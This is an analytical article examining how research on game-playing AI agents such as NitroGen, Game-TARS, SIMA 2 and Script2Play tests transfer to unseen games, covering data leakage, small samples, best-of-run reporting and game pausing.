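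The first test covers ten games, with three tasks per game and five rollouts per task, without fine-tuning for any game. Average task completion ranged from 38% to 62%, depending on the type of game and task. This is not a test on unseen games, because the agent had trained on the whole dataset. Magne and colleagues acknowledge that it may have already encountered parts of the fixed layouts. In the games that generate their levels, only the levels were new.

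To test the agent on unseen games, the team removed one game from the dataset, pretrained the agent on the rest and fine-tuned it on recordings of the missing game. They compared it with a network of the same architecture trained from scratch on the same recordings, with the same amount of computation. They did this for two games, a roguelike (a game with generated levels, here seen from above at an angle) and a 3D action role-playing game. Each held-out game probably needed its own pretraining run, which may be why they tested only two.

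Like the Toyota Research Institute's trials, this measures how much pretraining helps an agent learn something new. It doesn't show that NitroGen can play a game it has never seen. The January abstract left this distinction unclear, and The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to create universal AI agents for all worlds with NitroGen* reported a gain of up to 52% for an agent "dropped into unfamiliar games". The same claim begins with "When fine-tuned" in the abstract of the published conference version.

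### What "up to 52%" means

The table gives average task completion in percent, as read from the paper's charts.

| Game and recordings | Tasks | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike, 60 hours | All | 48.1 | 53.0 | 4.9 | 10% |
| Roguelike, 120 hours | All | 57.8 | 65.6 | 7.8 | 13% |
| Roguelike, 240 hours | All | 76.0 | 81.0 | 5.0 | 7% |
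| Action role-playing, 30 hours | Combat | 48.3 | 73.3 | 25.0 | 52% |
| Action role-playing, 30 hours | Navigation | 48.0 | 60.0 | 12.0 | 25% |
| Action role-playing, 30 hours | Specific to the game | 63.3 | 66.6 | 3.3 | 5% |

The 52% is the largest of six results and applies only to combat in one game. In the roguelike, the gain is 5 to 8 points and shows no clear trend as the amount of recordings increases. If we interpolate between the baseline's scores, a network trained from scratch would need about 85 to 90 hours of recordings to match the pretrained network's score with 60, and 160 to 170 hours to match its score with 120. Pretraining on 40,000 hours of other games therefore saved roughly 25 to 50 hours of recordings of the new game.

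These are also large amounts of data for a supposedly new game. Only 91 of the 1,079 games in NitroGen's dataset have more than 100 hours.

Magne and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped more in the action role-playing game because that genre makes up 35% of the training hours, compared with 5% for roguelikes. This is plausible, but the role-playing game was also tested with 30 hours of fine-tuning data and the roguelike with 60, and pretraining may help more when there is less fine-tuning data. Testing the roguelike with 30 hours would help separate the two explanations. The paper also doesn't state whether the baseline's image encoder started from pretrained weights. If it didn't, some of the gain may come from earlier training on ordinary images rather than on game videos.

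The paper doesn't report the number of rollouts, training seeds or confidence intervals for this experiment. If each score came from 15 rollouts that either succeeded or failed, the 95% interval for the 25-point combat gain would run from about −9 to 59 points. Reliably detecting the 4.9-point gain in the roguelike would take about 1,600 rollouts per model. Partial credit for unfinished tasks would narrow the interval and reduce the number of rollouts needed, but it's unclear whether any was given, because the paper uses "task completion" in its charts and "success rates" in its abstract.

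The score from a single training run can also be misleading. *MHWA* (2026) fine-tunes an agent on five held-out Atari games and lists the results for three training seeds separately. In Gravitar, the three runs scored 375, 272 and 284, compared with 173 for random play and 473 for DQN, an older agent. On a scale where random play is 0 and DQN is 1, the first seed reaches 0.67 and the second 0.33. The paper also mentions a better result from a run that used more compute, but leaves it out of the main comparison because it has only one seed.

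Another problem is that relative gains depend heavily on the baseline. A gain of 52% could take a success rate from 48.3% to 73.3%, but also from 2% to about 3%. With 100 rollouts per model, the second improvement is one extra success. The trend can also depend on whether successes or failures are counted. In the roguelike, the relative gain in completion falls from 10% with 60 hours to 7% with 240, while the relative reduction in failure rises from 9% to 21%.

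*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports later results for NitroGen in five new games, without fine-tuning. NitroGen averages 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the three games for which the paper also gives a random-play score, NitroGen averages 0.060 and random play averages 0.032. NitroGen therefore scores 86% higher than random play, but this relative gain is large because both scores are close to zero, and NitroGen is still almost useless in these games. The test puts NitroGen at a disadvantage because the games expect players to follow written instructions.

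### Game-TARS on the web, in Doom and in Minecraft

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent built on a vision-language model and trained on more than 20,000 hours of play in about 500 games. It uses a keyboard and mouse, so it needs no special connection to a new game. The paper tests it in four settings, one of which was clearly familiar:

| Test | Status according to the paper | Compared with |
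|---|---|---|
| Four 3D browser games from the website Poki | Unseen | GPT-5 and beginners |
| ViZDoom, four maps based on the shooter Doom | Unseen | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet |
| MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator | Unseen | General-purpose models |
| Minecraft | Familiar game, new tasks and worlds | Agents trained for Minecraft |

In the browser games, Game-TARS came close to the beginners in most games and beat them in two, Jump-Only and Airplane Flying. The human scores are the best from at least four people, and the two models' scores are the best of at least five runs. Reporting the best run favours inconsistent agents. An agent that scores 60 in 30% of its runs and 0 in the rest averages only 18, but it has an 83% chance of scoring 60 at least once in five runs. Its best score would therefore usually beat that of a player who scores 50 every time.

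In ViZDoom, the scores are averages over episodes. Liu and colleagues give them for each map:

| Map | Game-TARS | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle 1 | 18.87 | 12.59 | 7.51 | 7.34 |
| Battle 2 | 10.04 | 8.99 | 10.04 | 7.52 |
| Defend the Line | 15.24 | 10.24 | 15.24 | 10.24 |
| Defend the Center | 14.00 | 13.46 | 5.27 | 5.56 |
| Mean | 14.54 | 11.32 | 9.52 | 7.67 |

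Game-TARS has the highest mean, but most of its lead over GPT-5 comes from two maps. Its scores on Battle 2 and Defend the Line are identical to Gemini's, and GPT-5 and Claude have the same score on Defend the Line. Averages over many episodes rarely agree to two decimals, so some of these scores may have been copied incorrectly.

The Minecraft test covers more than 800 tasks, each run at least three times, in worlds left out of training. Game-TARS succeeded in 72% of tasks that involve exploring and handling objects, 55% of tasks with menus and 66% of combat tasks. Its average, 64.5%, is about twice that of OpenHA, an agent trained for Minecraft, and 1.8 times that of UI-TARS-1.5, the strongest other agent in the table.

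Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised the success rate in Minecraft, a game the agent had also trained on, from 42% to 65%. This suggests that experience in other games helps in Minecraft, although the larger amount of training could also explain the gain.

General-purpose models have since scored higher than Game-TARS on a Minecraft benchmark with the same three groups of tasks. Liu and colleagues report averages of 68.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, 74.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82.7% for Gemini 4 Argon.

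### What an agent may already know

A game left out of the training recordings may still resemble one that was included. A sequel, for example, may have the same controls, menus and enemies as the game before it. *NitroGen* identifies its two held-out games only by genre, so readers can't check whether the training set contained a sequel or a close imitation. Game-TARS was trained on shooting and racing games, so ViZDoom and the browser racing game are new titles in familiar genres.

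The base model is a second source of leakage. Doom and Temple Run (one of the four browser games) have been popular for many years, so a model trained on internet data has probably learned their rules even if the gameplay data included no recordings of them. Using this knowledge is not cheating and may be useful, but the claim is then that the agent has learned to act in a game it already had information about.

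*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. The paper distinguishes held-out states, which are new saved positions in familiar games, from held-out games, which have new visuals, menus and rules. The team excluded the held-out games from both the gameplay recordings and reinforcement learning.

One held-out game is ASKA, a Viking survival game that the team chose because it is recent and so should also be new to Gemini. But ASKA has been on sale since June 2024, about a year and a half before the report, so its release date is good evidence only if Gemini's training data ended before the game came out. The other is Minecraft, with 50 tasks and 15 starting configurations for each. The team used it to test how far Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft helps an agent that has never practised the game. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the public announcement,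 nevertheless describes Minecraft as "a game it has never seen before".

The people tested on the held-out games had general gaming experience but had never played either game. They received written instructions on the controls and basic rules. This makes them a fairer comparison than experts, although the agent may have had more information about Minecraft than they did.

According to Google DeepMind, SIMA 2 is far more successful than its predecessor at carrying out instructions, particularly in games it has not trained on. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the best-known figures, 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, but these are success rates in the training games and so are not evidence of performance in new ones. SIMA 2 has also acted in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates on demand. No recording of such a world can exist beforehand, but the team assessed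 SIMA 2's behaviour there only qualitatively.

Developers can also introduce bias by choosing test games after they have built the agent. REGENT's Atari games came from a list that others had fixed in advance, but the four browser games used to test Game-TARS did not. Nothing suggests that the *Game-TARS* team picked them to suit its agent.

### New and private games

A newly made game can't be in older training data. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rebuild 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam. People then played each version and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to make. The team published 10% of the games and kept the rest private so that developers can't train on them.

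The games are newly written programs based on existing games. People who compared clips of the new versions and the originals rated the similarity of their rules at 86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games. Training on text about an original may therefore help a model play the copy. Private games can also leak gradually, since testing a commercial model means sending screenshots to the company that runs it. The team plans to keep adding new games, which would limit both problems.

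Ying and colleagues compared seven general-purpose models with 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes. Each model played every game three times. The best model reached 8.5% of the human median, and the top six did not differ significantly. With 100 games, the result depends much less on which games happened to be chosen than it does in a test with four.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which low scores pull down strongly, so it is not the score of a typical game. The models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games, and the team counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%. Suppose a model scores 1% in 35 games and 25% in the other 65. Its ordinary average is 17%, but its geometric mean is 8%. Lowering the minimum to 0.1% would cut the geometric mean to under 4% without any change in how the model played. The gap between models and people was large by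 any measure.

None of the seven models is still current. Luo and colleagues mention a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 play unfamiliar games without written instructions and must work out the goal themselves.

### Training on generated games

Another remedy is to control the training data, as Liu and colleagues did in November 2026 with an agent called Script2Play. A coding agent wrote 41 games for the Roblox platform, together with scripted experts that play well because they can read the exact position of every object. The team recorded 150 hours of these experts in Roblox and Minecraft and fine-tuned a small vision-language model on the recordings. Because the team made or scripted everything in this dataset, it knows which games the agent practised.

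Script2Play was tested without further training on five games from *OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark of twelve newly built Unreal Engine 5 games. Its fine-tuning data contained no games from that engine. It averaged 0.640, compared with 0.473 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, and 0.361 for the best agent trained on human play. In ViZDoom, which was also unseen in training, it averaged 12.92, below Game-TARS but above GPT-5.

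This is much stronger evidence of transfer to unseen games than NitroGen's fine-tuning experiment, but it covers only five games. The reported 95% interval for the average score, 0.582 to 0.699, is based on how scores vary between the five episodes played of each game. The agent's scores range from 0.374 to 1.000. If we treat the games as a sample from a larger set, the interval for the average runs from about 0.25 to the maximum of 1, and the interval for the lead over Gemini runs from −0.13 to 0.47.

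The training games were also not chosen independently of the tests. Liu and colleagues surveyed popular games and the tasks in public benchmarks before deciding how much of each skill to include. They limited the test to 3D games with instructions, which match the training data.

The ablation compared seven smaller versions of the agent, each trained on a different combination of combat, parkour and dodging. In Monster Shoot, all versions without combat training scored 0, and the version trained only on combat scored 0.722. Adding parkour to dodging lowered the score in the dodging game from 0.744 to 0.427, so more variety did not always help. The agent can therefore use a practised skill in a game with new graphics and physics, but there is no sign that it can learn a skill it never practised.

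### When the game waits for the model

Large models often need longer to choose an action than a fast game allows, so researchers pause the game while the model computes. The score then depends partly on the software that pauses the game.

Magne and colleagues checked whether pausing changes a game's physics. They recorded people's button presses and replayed them with and without pauses. Both replays drifted from the original at the same rate, so pausing apparently does not alter the physics. The check does not measure how well NitroGen would play in real time, which the team leaves to future work.

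*Game-TARS* also paused the browser games for its models. If the beginners played without pauses, as people normally do, they had to react to obstacles in real time, while the models could consider them without time pressure. Two of the four tests lasted only 20 seconds, so slow reactions would have hurt the beginners' results a lot.

In the tests by Ying and colleagues, the game paused after every second of play while the model planned the next second in five steps. The models took 24 to 36 minutes to play two minutes of a game, 12 to 18 times as long as people took. Without pauses, each plan would have arrived at least ten seconds too late. Even with them, the models were at a disadvantage because they couldn't react to anything that happened within the second they had planned.

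How much a model reasons before acting is another setting that changes scores. *Game-TARS* compares three modes of the same agent:

| Reasoning | Minecraft, success rate | Doom, score | Racing, seconds (lower is better) | 2048, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 | 445 |
| Before every action | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 | 986 |
| Only at selected moments | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 | 924 |

Reasoning before every action more than doubled the score in 2048, a number puzzle, and almost halved it in Doom. The paper attributes the loss in Doom partly to delay and partly to faulty reasoning, such as the agent wrongly concluding that it had reached its goal. GPT-5's average in ViZDoom was 11.3. If the Doom scores in this table come from the same maps as that average, Game-TARS would beat GPT-5 only when it doesn't reason before every action.

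Software can also help a model improve between attempts. In *OmniGameArena*, a second model reviews each round of play and rewrites short written advice for the model playing. The benchmark reports the first score separately from later ones, and tests the advice on held-out variants of the task. A score after several rounds is not comparable with another model's first score, even if both played the same unseen game.
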